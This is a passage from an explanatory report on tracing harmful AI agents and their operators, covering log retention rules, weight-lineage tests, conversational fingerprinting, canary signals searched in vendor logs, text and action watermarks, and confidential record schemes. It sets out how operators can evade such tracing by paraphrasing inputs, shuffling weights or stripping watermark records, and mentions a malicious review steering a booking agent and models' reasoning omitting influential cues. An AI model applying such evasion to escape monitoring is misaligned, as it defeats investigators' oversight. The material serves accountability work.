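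Reasoning text fills only part of this gap. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but vendors of leading models usually withhold the full reasoning. They also cite studies in which models often failed to mention cues that had influenced their answers. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead, then check it against what the agent read and did.

Other agents may leave less evidence of their actions. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier study that recovered no structured record of tool calls from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents. AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging.

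### When a re-run gives a different result

Giving the agent the same request again may not fill the gaps, because the agent may act differently. Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave the same way each time, even when they kept every setting they controlled the same. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. An investigator who looked only for a scheduled task could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the request.

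They trace the variation to random choices in the model's output, small differences in the assembled context, and changing replies from outside services. Exact arithmetic of the kind Cankaya demonstrated could remove some of this variation, but only if the original weights, context and outside replies are available. An operator that rents its model would also need the vendor's help. The version name may not be enough to identify what ran, because the vendor can change the software around the model.

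Repeated runs can still test an explanation. If the booking agent pays the fake hotel in 60 of 100 runs with the malicious review and in none of 100 runs without it, the review very probably influenced the payment. If the agent doesn't pay the fake hotel in any run, the review might be irrelevant, or the investigator might have the wrong context. The original log is still the best evidence of what the agent did that day, because repeated runs are only evidence of how it tends to behave.

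### How long operators have to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers must keep those logs for at least six months, and some financial companies may have to keep them longer, as Birkholz and colleagues explain in their draft on conversation records. Authorities can request the logs. For certain biometric identification systems, the logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

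"High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems used for decisions such as hiring and credit scoring. An agent that books hotels would probably fall outside it. The act's duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems. The dates in the original text may no longer apply, so an investigator has to check which rules were in force on the day of the incident.

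Other rules can require longer retention, while many systems delete their logs much sooner:

| Rule or practice | Retention period |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's runtime logs | 24 hours, with deletion at the next cleanup |
| Anthropic's default for inputs and outputs, as of 2025 | 30 days, or up to two years after a detected policy violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At least 6 months |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard | 12 months, with 3 months immediately available |
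| US federal cloud services | 12 months in active storage and 18 more in cold storage |

Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent conversations for at least 12 months. If Ana noticed the fraud after three months, the model vendor might already have deleted its copy under a 30-day policy. Some vendors offer approved customers zero-retention agreements, and under one of these the vendor might never have stored a copy. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents can make purchases or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident.

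Keeping a root for years doesn't help if the operator deletes the entries beneath it. But keeping every conversation for years would expose a lot of private information, and EU privacy law requires companies to limit the personal data they hold.

A log can allow private text to be deleted if each entry contains a salted commitment to the text instead of the text itself. The operator stores the text and salt separately and can later delete both. An investigator can still verify the chain and see when the entry was made and that its text is missing. The operator should also log the deletion with its date and reason, so that an investigator can distinguish a routine deletion after 12 months from one made the day after a complaint.

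## Tracing models and agents that carry no usable record

An exact hash stops matching if a single bit changes, and an agent without a token may leave its victim with only a few messages. Investigators can still look for traces in the model's weights, in its replies and in the logs of the company that hosts it. These traces help identify the model and who runs the agent, but identifying the model seldom reveals who runs the agent, because thousands of customers can rent the same model.

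### Comparing weights

A product's name may not reveal which model is inside. Cisco gives the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built partly on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. Companies that download models also rarely record how they change them, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

If investigators have the files of two models, they can test whether the weights share an origin. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. The simplest test pairs up corresponding weights, *a* from one model and *b* from the other, and calculates their cosine similarity:

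similarity = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²)

Identical weights score 1, and unrelated weights that average zero score close to 0. With a million such weights, the score would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.001 by chance, so a score of 0.9 would be overwhelming evidence of a shared origin.

A thief can defeat this simple version without harming the model. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the thief can shuffle one layer and make the matching change in the next. The shuffled model gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Better tests also measure properties that shuffling doesn't affect. For example, a model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word. Shuffling the positions in every embedding the same way leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged.

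Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool released in April 2026, combines five measurements of the weights. Two cover the embeddings. The other three cover small layers that change little during fine-tuning, how the size of the weights varies through the network, and how similar the weights are when compared directly. The kit leaves the tokenizer out of its result because unrelated models, such as StableLM and Pythia, often share one.

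Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones. The kit made four errors, all after drastic changes such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. It can also classify two models as related because their architecture settings are identical, without comparing their weights. That shortcut isn't reliable enough for an investigation because, as Cisco points out, a settings file can't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently.

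Experts can also disagree about what "related" means. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Cisco counts formal distillation as descent, while *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts distilled models as unrelated because they inherit no weights. Two experts who agree on every measurement could therefore give a court opposite answers about whether two models are related.

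*Training Leaves Traces* compared seven tests on small models with known ancestry. Three of the tests, including plain cosine similarity, perfectly separated 21 related pairs of language models, each with about 30 million parameters, from 24 unrelated pairs. Success on small models after changes such as fine-tuning and quantization doesn't show that a test would work on a large model that a thief had tried to disguise.

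A match between two models doesn't show which came first. It also doesn't prove copying, because two companies that fine-tune the same open model will produce similar weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series, and then to tell apart close relatives with the same base. An investigator would still need release dates or saved checkpoints to establish who copied whom.

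Weight comparisons are often most useful for checking a specific claim. *modelDNA* (2026) describes the case of Reflection-70B, which was marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. Members of the public compared its weights with those of other models and found that the evidence did not support the claims. The paper's tool can also estimate how a merged model was composed, such as 60% of one model and 40% of another, from samples of the weights.

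### Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

A model's ancestry can sometimes be traced even after a change of publisher. Nvidia documents which of its Nemotron models it built from its own weights, from Meta's Llama or from Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this documentation to check two tests made by their employers, Cisco and VAIL.

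Cisco's test found the 15 models with the most similar weights to each Nemotron model in a catalogue of 184. VAIL's test compared behaviour and found the 100 nearest models in a catalogue of 1,159. The researchers then counted how many of these neighbours were Qwen models:

| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, weights test | Qwen share of neighbours, behaviour test |
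|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Qwen models were 1.74 times as common near the Qwen-based Nemotron models as in the whole catalogue under the weights test (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02), and 1.89 times as common under the behaviour test (1.53 to 2.24). Qwen's popularity doesn't explain the pattern, because neither test found more Qwen models than expected near models from Google or Meta. The evidence was weaker for all 37 Nemotron models in Cisco's catalogue together, with a ratio of 1.27 (0.99 to 1.56).

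These averages are weak evidence about any single model. A Qwen-based Nemotron model had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, compared with about two expected by chance. Under the behaviour test, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for those with Nvidia's own weights, so an unknown model with a share of 30% could belong to either group.

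The two tests give different results for the models with Nvidia's own weights. Their weights look no more similar to Qwen's than expected, but their behaviour looks somewhat more similar. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave more like Qwen without making their weights more similar. Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the catalogues. In a summary of the study, Cisco calls such fingerprints "evidence for further inquiry, not automatic proof of risk".

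### Identifying a model from its replies

Even VAIL's behaviour test needs the numerical scores behind a model's choice of words, which a scam victim never sees. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses ordinary conversations instead. A "detective" agent chatted with other agents about topics such as customer support and negotiation, avoiding trick questions that might alert the operator. This produced 240,000 transcripts from six base models and 40 system prompts.

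The first experiment used a classifier trained on word choice, character sequences, punctuation and reply length. It named the right base model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation, and distinguished two sizes of the same model with 95% accuracy. But it had only six models to choose from, so if a scammer used a seventh, it would still name one of the six. The researchers estimate that the classifier needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and system prompt, which is impractical when operators can rewrite their prompts at any time.

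Their second experiment avoided this problem by testing only whether two conversations came from the same agent. An investigator could use this test to link scam messages on two websites, or to check whether a vendor had quietly changed its model. The researchers trained the test on 15 system prompts and tried it on five new ones. Every pair in the main test used the same base model, so only the hidden instructions could differ.

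They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The AUC was 0.768 with one conversation from each agent, 0.83 with five and 0.943 with 50. With one conversation each, the test found only 36.7% of true matches at a threshold that wrongly linked 9.5% of non-matching pairs. With 50, it found 76.1% and wrongly linked 7.3%. An investigator can fairly easily collect 50 conversations from a company's chatbot, but a scammer might disappear after three.

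An operator could try to disguise an agent's style by having another model paraphrase every reply. This lowered the AUC by about 0.10, but using ten conversations from each agent brought it back to 0.94. The test may therefore depend more on what an agent does in a conversation than on how it phrases things.

White and colleagues also tried the test outside the laboratory. On five airlines' chatbots, it reached an AUC of 0.867 to 0.927, depending on how much text it used, even after they removed the airlines' names and opening messages and randomised the flight details. On suspected scammers' messages, the AUC was 0.96 at first but fell to 0.81 after they removed messages that an account had repeated word for word. They counted messages as having the same source if they came from the same account, not the same gang. The test could therefore mistake two gangs that bought the same scam script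 for one, or one gang that used several scripts for several.

### Why a match is not proof

A test with impressive accuracy can still accuse mostly innocent models. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 candidates, one of which is the true source. The test catches 95% of true matches and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- true matches expected: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false matches expected: 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

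That is about ten false matches for each true one, so a match has about a 9% chance of being right. Searching more models makes this worse. Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA*. A 1% error rate across all of them would produce about 29,000 false matches.

Other evidence can shorten the list of candidates before the test. If download records and a former employee's statement leave only five, the same test would produce on average 0.95 true matches and 0.04 false ones, so a match would be right about 96% of the time. But if the true source is not among the five, every match will be false.

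A second test on the original 1,000 candidates would also help. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about nine in ten candidates that passed both tests would be genuine. But the mistakes may have a common cause. For instance, two unrelated models trained on the same data could resemble each other in several ways.

*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed match, so its tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. Chang and colleagues go further and don't accept statistical similarity alone as proof that one model was derived from another. They require documentation that names the parent model, verification from checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis. A match can still justify asking a developer for those records.

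### Finding the operator with a canary

Even if investigators know which model a scam agent uses, nothing in the scam messages shows which account is responsible. The victim sees only those messages. The vendor can see the account, but it may be serving millions of conversations at the time and doesn't know which of them is harming someone. This gap between what the victim and the vendor can see also delayed the tracing of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

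Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose closing it with canaries, distinctive content placed where an agent will read it. If police take over a victim's side of a conversation with a scam agent, the protocol works like this:

1. The police write a reply that contains secretly chosen signals, such as an invented reference number, and send it to the agent.
2. They note the time, say 2:05 pm, and ask each likely model vendor to search its logs from 2:03 to 2:07.
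3. Each vendor counts how many of the signals appear in the text that each session sent to the model during that window. It lists the sessions that contain at least *m* of them.
4. The vendor reviews the accounts behind those sessions. It can warn or suspend an operator, or give the police the operator's details if they have legal authority to receive them.

The search takes place inside the vendor, so the police don't see other customers' conversations. Operators don't have to register their agents in advance.

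Some agents don't accept incoming messages. To trace an agent moving through a company's servers, investigators would have to guess which file it will open next, plant a canary there and set an alert for when the agent reads it. If they guess wrong, they learn nothing, but they don't accuse anyone falsely.

### Exact text and meaning

The simplest canary is an exact piece of text, such as the code RMA-7T4Q19. When the operator wasn't filtering the agent's input, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in a conversation or in a test server's replies. A long random code is very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session by chance.

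Ordinary software can accidentally destroy an exact code. A voice agent may transcribe it incorrectly, and a web agent may summarise the page before passing it to the model. In tests on web pages, codes in the best visible positions still reached the model more than 60% of the time after another model had extracted the page's content. Codes are more likely to survive in useful text than in invisible tags. In a test of a filter meant to remove tracking codes from a server's replies, codes in file names survived 90% of the time, compared with only 24% for those in a page's hidden metadata.

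A criminal can defeat exact codes by having another model rewrite everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning, such as the caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page. Many callers are angry, so a single property like that can't identify the session. The investigators instead choose a secret combination of properties, perhaps five from a list of 30, and the vendor looks for sessions with at least three of them.

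The table gives results for five planted properties. In simple rewriting, the attacker paraphrased everything. In targeted rewriting, the attacker knew the full list of possible properties and tried to replace each one it found.

| Setting | Matches required | Found without evasion | After simple rewriting | After targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
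| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

False matches matter because vendors handle many conversations at once. If 10,000 conversations were active during the four-minute window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag 150 of them. With nine planted properties, of which six had to match, the rate fell to 0.20%, or 20 conversations, but the search found only 79.0% of the marked conversations.

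Investigators could also plant a different set of properties in a later message. At the original 1.5% rate, only about two of the 10,000 sessions would match both sets by chance, if the errors were independent. They might not be, because a company whose agents handle angry customers all day could match both sets. The vendor should read the matching sessions before it suspends anyone.

### What evasion costs the criminal

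Targeted rewriting worked best in conversations, where each property appears in only one or two places. A web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and body text, so a rewriter has more to change. Planting nine properties in a conversation only partly offset this weakness. Under targeted rewriting, the search found 92% of marked conversations when it required two matches and 47% when it required four, but requiring only two also flags more unmarked sessions.

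Rewriting also damages the information the agent needs. In conversations with nine planted properties, it more than doubled the messages' length and removed 28% of names and similar details, and 27% of numbers. A scam agent that loses a quarter of the numbers it receives may get a victim's bank details wrong. In the hacking exercises, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another. The experiments were small, and planting the canaries sometimes changed the success rate even without a rewriter.

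An attacker that knows the rules could instead ignore any message that looks marked. But it doesn't know which properties the investigators chose, so it has to check for every property on the list. In the test with nine planted properties and six required matches, it would have had to discard any conversation with six or more of the listed properties. That's 84.0% of ordinary conversations, enough to ruin most scams. The corresponding figures were 45.9% for web pages and 42.7% for hacking exercises, under slightly different settings.

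The results are promising but come from artificial conditions. A small model wrote the conversations. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises was estimated from only 150 sessions, and the researchers chose that detector's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the marks easier to detect.

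### Searching the logs

The work a search takes grows in proportion to the number of sessions in the time window, so knowing the time precisely reduces it a lot. Searching for an exact code in the vendor's stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching for it in ordinary text. The benchmark used 2,000 to 13,000 documents, far fewer than a large vendor would have to search, though a vendor could divide the work among many machines.

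Searching sessions by meaning takes more work because a small classifier has to score every session. Vendors already run similar classifiers to detect misuse, but they would also have to keep either the text or the model's internal signals until a request arrived.

The protocol depends on several conditions, and a determined criminal can avoid at least one of them:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
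|---|---|
| A vendor hosts the agent's model | The operator runs an open model on its own machines |
| The vendor still has logs linked to accounts | A zero-retention agreement applies, or the vendor has already deleted the logs |
| The vendor searches honestly and keeps the request secret | The vendor protects or warns its customer |
| The agent reads the content and passes it to the model | The canary is in the wrong place, or a summary leaves it out |

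Criminals use hosted models despite the risk because these models are convenient and often more capable. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. But as open models improve, more criminals may no longer need a vendor.

The account may not belong to the culprit either. If the agent uses a stolen key, the search will lead to the key's owner, another victim. If the operator buys access through a reseller, the vendor may find only the reseller's account, and the reseller would have to search its own logs for the customer. Investigators may also have to send the request to several vendors, because they can't tell from the agent's messages which one it uses.

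### Watermarks prepared in advance

A canary can help trace an agent after it has started causing harm, as long as the agent is still active. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in an agent's output, so it can help trace the agent after it has stopped, but only if someone set up the watermark beforehand.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) uses watermarks to show which of several agents wrote each part of a document. Suppose one agent researches a company, another analyses its accounts and a third writes the conclusion. Someone then pastes the result into an email without the agents' names. If a figure turns out to be false, an auditor can check that passage for the agents' watermarks to find out which one wrote it.

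In Nian and colleagues' scheme, each agent watermarks its text using a secret key that makes certain words slightly more likely, and the preferred words change with the preceding text. An auditor holds a registry of the keys and tests short stretches of text against each one. A point where the best-matching key changes is probably the boundary between two agents' work. Nian and colleagues assume that every agent cooperates, but a criminal could avoid the watermark by using software without it.

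Chocron and colleagues object that a text watermark identifies at best the model, not the account. A vendor could in principle weaken that objection by giving every account its own key, but the base-rate problem would then return. With a million accounts and a one-in-a-million chance of a false match for each key, a search of all the keys would produce one false match on average.

A text watermark may also disappear when software turns an agent's output into a log of tool calls. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the agent's actions instead. It is unrelated to the TRACE specification for operators' records, so "the trajectory watermark" is a clearer name (a trajectory is the record of what an agent did). The method is meant for disputes in which a reseller holds the logs and wants to hide whose agent it is selling.

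The first of its two marks affects which action the agent picks when several would be reasonable. Suppose the agent would open a hotel website with a probability of 70% and a map with a probability of 30%. The secret key and the preceding actions give each option a number between 0 and 1, say 0.5 for the website and 0.8 for the map. The agent picks the option with the larger value of

number<sup>1 ÷ probability</sup>

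The website gets 0.5<sup>1/0.7</sup> = 0.37 and the map gets 0.8<sup>1/0.3</sup> = 0.48, so the agent opens the map. Over many such decisions it still picks the website 70% of the time, so the mark doesn't change how the agent behaves on average. But the chosen actions tend to have high numbers, and anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and see this. If the agent has only one sensible action, the decision adds no evidence.

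The second mark adds a harmless extra record to the log after some decisions, in a pattern set by another key. The chance that an unmarked log of 30 decisions would match the whole pattern is at most about one in a billion.

Changing the recorded actions damages the first mark, while deleting records damages the second, the pattern of extra records. In tests, the first mark remained detectable after 70% of the records of what the agent's tools returned were randomly deleted, and no amount of rewriting affected the second. Only severe combinations hid both marks, such as deleting 70% of those records and changing 60% of the actions.

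A clever reseller could look for the extra records, which add no new information, and delete only those instead of deleting records at random. It could then change the recorded actions. This would probably remove both marks and leave the rest of the log intact. The agent's provider could expose the changes by comparing the log with its own record of what ran, but a provider with a reliable record has less need for a watermark.

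Long tasks give the detector more useful decisions to examine. In household tasks with 23 to 25 steps, the first mark identified 87–94% of single trajectories at a false-match rate of 1%, and the second identified about 85%. Shorter tasks had fewer than two useful decisions each on average, so the detector needed about ten tasks. The extra records added 11 or 12 entries to the log of each household task and did not reduce the agent's success rate.

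The trajectory watermark requires the provider to control how the agent picks its actions and to keep the keys. The investigator also needs to know which actions were available at each step, and few ordinary logs record this. If the reseller secretly switches to another company's model, the missing watermark may reveal the switch but won't identify the new model. Even a clear match identifies only the provider's agent, so the investigator still needs account records to find the customer who was using it.

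## Giving investigators access without a public registry

An investigator who traces a harmful agent to an account with a vendor still needs the vendor's records, which also describe thousands of customers who did nothing wrong. Publishing every record would give the investigator access, but it would also help rivals, thieves and hostile governments. The alternative is to let an investigator with good reason open a few records while the rest stay closed.

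### What the records reveal

| Record | What an investigator can learn | What a rival or attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have a chip, and where | A company's computing capacity and the addresses of its data centres |
| Job record | Which computation ran, when and for whom | Which research is growing and which has stopped |
| Weight hash | Whether two model files are the same | When the company replaces a model |
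| Agent log | Why an agent acted as it did | Customers' messages, plans and sometimes passwords |
| Security report | How the company protected its weights | Where the protection is thin |

A rival can learn a lot from job records without seeing any code. Suppose a company runs forty experiments on 64 chips each, then a single job on 4,096 chips for 30 days. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip, the large job comes to about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The rival could guess that one of the experiments had worked and estimate the size of the next model months before its release.

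Even a public list of project names can do harm. If a register had listed a job called "P-256 key recovery" in autumn 2026, attackers would have learned which signature scheme might be breakable while much of the internet still relied on it. A name like "toxin screening" would show a thief which team's passwords to steal. Companies could switch to meaningless code names, but then the list would be useless to the public.

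### Who holds the records

These designs can be combined, and some of them work much better together.

| Design | Holder of the records | Who can open them | What leaks in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Government or industry body | Anyone | Everything on the register |
| Confidential government register | Regulator | Authorised officials | Everything, to those officials |
| Tracing on request | Each company | The company, when it receives a valid request | The record requested; the company also learns of the inquiry |
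| Commitments lodged with a regulator | Company; the regulator has only hashes | The company | The timing of deposits and any record opened |
| Escrow (encrypted copies kept by a third party) | Storage provider | Several keyholders acting together | The amount of data stored |
| Evaluation in the company's facility | Company | Inspectors on the site | The agreed result and whatever the inspectors remember |
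| Zero-knowledge proof | Company | Nobody | That a particular statement is true |

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would add each model before release and confirm or correct its entry twice a year. Each entry would include the model's size, the computation and data used to train it, the hardware, the safety test results and the security around its key components. A regulator could then search every company's registered models at once, for example to find those trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

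McKernon and colleagues want the register to be "pragmatically confidential", but one stolen password could expose every company's entries, including descriptions of their security. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting verification to very large computations, which use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

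Investigators can trace items on request without a central database. American police trace guns this way because federal law forbids a national register of gun owners. A federal agency gives the serial number to the manufacturer, which identifies the wholesaler. The wholesaler identifies the dealer, who looks up the first buyer in its paperwork. An investigator could similarly trace a smuggled chip from Nvidia to the server maker and then to the distributor, without learning where any other chip went. The trail would still end if it reached a shell company that had closed, and any company along the way could have lost or altered its records.

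### Opening one record out of 10,000

Lodging commitments makes tracing more reliable, because a company can't alter its records later without a mismatch. Suppose a data centre has run 10,000 jobs in the past year. It lodges one hash covering all of them with the regulator, and updates it every night:

1. The company adds a different random salt to each record and hashes them. It adds dummy entries to bring the list up to 16,384, builds a Merkle tree and sends the root to the regulator, which timestamps it.
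2. Later, an investigator with cause asks which job was using a certain network address at 2:05 am on 3 March.
3. The company hands over that job's record, its salt and 14 further hashes.
4. The investigator hashes the record with its salt, combines the result with the 14 hashes in turn and compares the final hash with the root lodged that night.

Fourteen hashes are enough because 2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384. They take up 448 bytes, and the regulator never holds the other 9,999 records.

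Without salts, the investigator could work out some of those records by guessing. If each record contained only a date and a chip count between 1 and 1,000, there would be 1,000 × 365 = 365,000 possible records. One of the 14 hashes belongs to a single neighbouring record, and a laptop could hash all 365,000 possibilities in about a second to find the match. Another covers two records, which have 365,000², or about 133 billion, possible combinations. A fast graphics card could try them all in under a minute. A secret 128-bit salt in each record multiplies the possibilities for that record by 2<sup>128</sup>, which is too many to guess.

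The opened record may still contain more than the investigator needs. If the company salts and hashes each field separately, it can reveal the account and the times but not the name of the dataset. The request also reveals to the company which job the investigator is interested in.

A record's position in the tree can also reveal information. If the list is in time order, two opened records show roughly how many jobs started between them. Shuffling the list hides this, but it also removes evidence that a regulator could use. When two neighbouring records in a time-ordered list have start times of 1:50 and 2:40, the company has in effect declared that no job started in between.

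None of this exposes a job that the company left out. To find one, the investigator would need outside evidence, such as unexplained chip-hours or a network tap. The company could also refuse to open a record or claim to have lost it. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. An AI rule could make the refusal itself a violation.

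### Splitting the key

Escrow keeps records available if the company loses or withholds them. The company encrypts a copy of each record and stores it with a third party, and several keyholders each receive a share of the decryption key. A simple form of secret sharing uses a straight line whose height at position 0 is the key. Suppose the key is 42 and the company secretly picks a slope of 7. The shares are the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 49, 56 and 63. Anyone with the first two shares can see that the line rises by 7 at each step and so starts at 42. Someone with only the 49 can't tell whether the line started at 42, 48 or 9. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so one share reveals nothing about the key.

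The three keyholders might be the company, the regulator and a court. The regulator couldn't browse the records alone, but it could open a record together with the company in a routine case, or with the court if the company objected.

If a thief had an independent 5% chance of stealing each share over ten years, the chance of getting at least two of the three would be about 0.7%. The spare keyholder also makes emergency access more reliable. If each keyholder is independently unreachable 10% of the time, a system that requires two out of two keyholders fails 19% of the time, while a system that requires any two out of three fails 2.8% of the time.

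A dishonest company could put nonsense in escrow, since nobody looks at the contents until something goes wrong. The keyholders can test for this by opening a few random records and checking them against the lodged root. Theft is harder to guard against, because someone could copy the encrypted records today and read them years later if the encryption weakens. A second copy of customers' conversations may create more risk than it removes. Escrow makes more sense for job records, which are smaller and less personal.

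### Getting an answer without taking the records

Some questions, such as whether a dataset was meant for designing vaccines or weapons, require a person to examine the material. A biologist could read the dataset in the company's building and take away only a conclusion. Machines can do part of the work, as in the sealed room that Cankaya proposes for evaluating recorded network traffic. The visitor has to know that the files are genuine, so the company should show that they match a commitment it filed before the investigation began.

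Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. An inspector who may ask only whether a job used more than a given number of chips could start with 500, then ask about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would be enough to identify any number from 1 to 1,000. The rules therefore have to limit the series of questions as well as each question.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Many of these proofs take place over repeated rounds. In each round, the company commits to a disguised version of its evidence, and the regulator then picks one of two questions at random. If the company's statement is true, it can answer either question. If the statement is false, the company can prepare for only one and gets caught half the time, so its chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in a million. The regulator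 learns nothing else from the exchange, because it could have written a convincing imitation on its own by choosing the questions in advance.

Totals are among the easier things to prove. A Pedersen commitment hides a number, such as a job's chip-hours, in a form that still allows addition:

commitment = *g*<sup>hours</sup> × *h*<sup>salt</sup>

Here *g* and *h* are public values in a mathematical group where nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponents. Multiplying the commitments for a job of 300 hours and a job of 500 hours gives

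*g*<sup>300</sup>*h*<sup>*a*</sup> × *g*<sup>500</sup>*h*<sup>*b*</sup> = *g*<sup>800</sup>*h*<sup>*a*+*b*</sup>

The company reveals only the total, 800 hours, and the sum of the salts, *a* + *b*. The regulator can then check the total without learning the size of either job. The company could hide 200 hours by inventing a job of −200 hours, so it also has to prove in zero knowledge that no job has negative hours. A regulator could use this method to compare a cluster's recorded hours with its capacity.

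The proof covers only the numbers the company committed to, so it can't show that they are true or that no job is missing. Proving that a large model ran correctly takes far more computation than proving a sum, and usually many times as much as running the model. Pedersen commitments also often use elliptic curves, so if the weakness Valsorda suspects is real, a company might be able to open an old commitment to a false total, though the individual numbers would stay secret.

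### From a trigger to published findings

These methods still need rules about when to use them. Suppose an attack at 2:05 am on 3 March shuts down a hospital's booking system, and the hospital's firewall log points to an address in a data centre. An investigation could widen in stages:

1. The investigator shows the firewall log to a judge or another independent official, who decides whether it is a good enough trigger.
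2. The official orders the data centre, and any model vendor involved, to preserve their records from 1 to 5 March. Nobody hands anything over yet.
3. The investigator asks a narrow question, such as which job was using that address between 2:00 and 2:10.
4. If the answer justifies it, the official approves wider disclosure, perhaps of the account's other jobs and the name of whoever paid for them.
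5. Once the companies have fixed the weakness, the investigator publishes the cause, the harm and the safeguards that failed. Patients' details and reusable attack code stay confidential.

The preservation order can be broad because it discloses nothing, and it has to come early because records may be deleted quickly. OpenClaw may delete its runtime logs after 24 hours, and a vendor may delete conversations after 30 days. A vendor that discovers an incident on day 20 and reports it 15 days later could have lost the evidence by then. The order should also forbid the data centre from warning the customer. If lives are at risk, the investigator could ask the narrow question first and seek approval within a day.

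Investigators can misuse access as well. An official might look up a former partner's agent, or check the chips of a friend's competitor as a favor. A tamper-evident log should therefore record every query, who made it, the legal reason for it and who approved it. An independent inspector can read the log, while the public sees only the number of queries and refusals. Companies should keep their own lists of the requests they receive, so that comparing them with the log reveals any requests made off the record.

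### What the laws publish and what they keep confidential

The EU and three American states mostly publish facts about companies and products, and keep incident reports confidential. The current *Article 71* of the EU AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex 8*, the entries include a system's status, the countries where it is available and its instructions for use. They describe the product, so they would help an investigator find the responsible company but not the computation that produced the system.

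The European Commission's *Article 49* requires AI systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to be registered in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. The AI Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, restricts that section to the Commission and national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules for products on sale. Secrecy may stop criminals from learning how to avoid a police system, but it also prevents people whom the system wrongly flags from looking it up.

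The rules for high-risk systems will apply later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover frontier models, which California and Illinois define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California and New York require identical public safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois requires similar documents but gives large developers until 2028 to publish their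 frameworks.

| Law | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours, for the same risk |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours, for the same risk |

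The EU deadlines come from Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* and run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The authority then has seven days to act under the European Commission's *Article 73*. The American deadlines are in GovBuddy's copy of California's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

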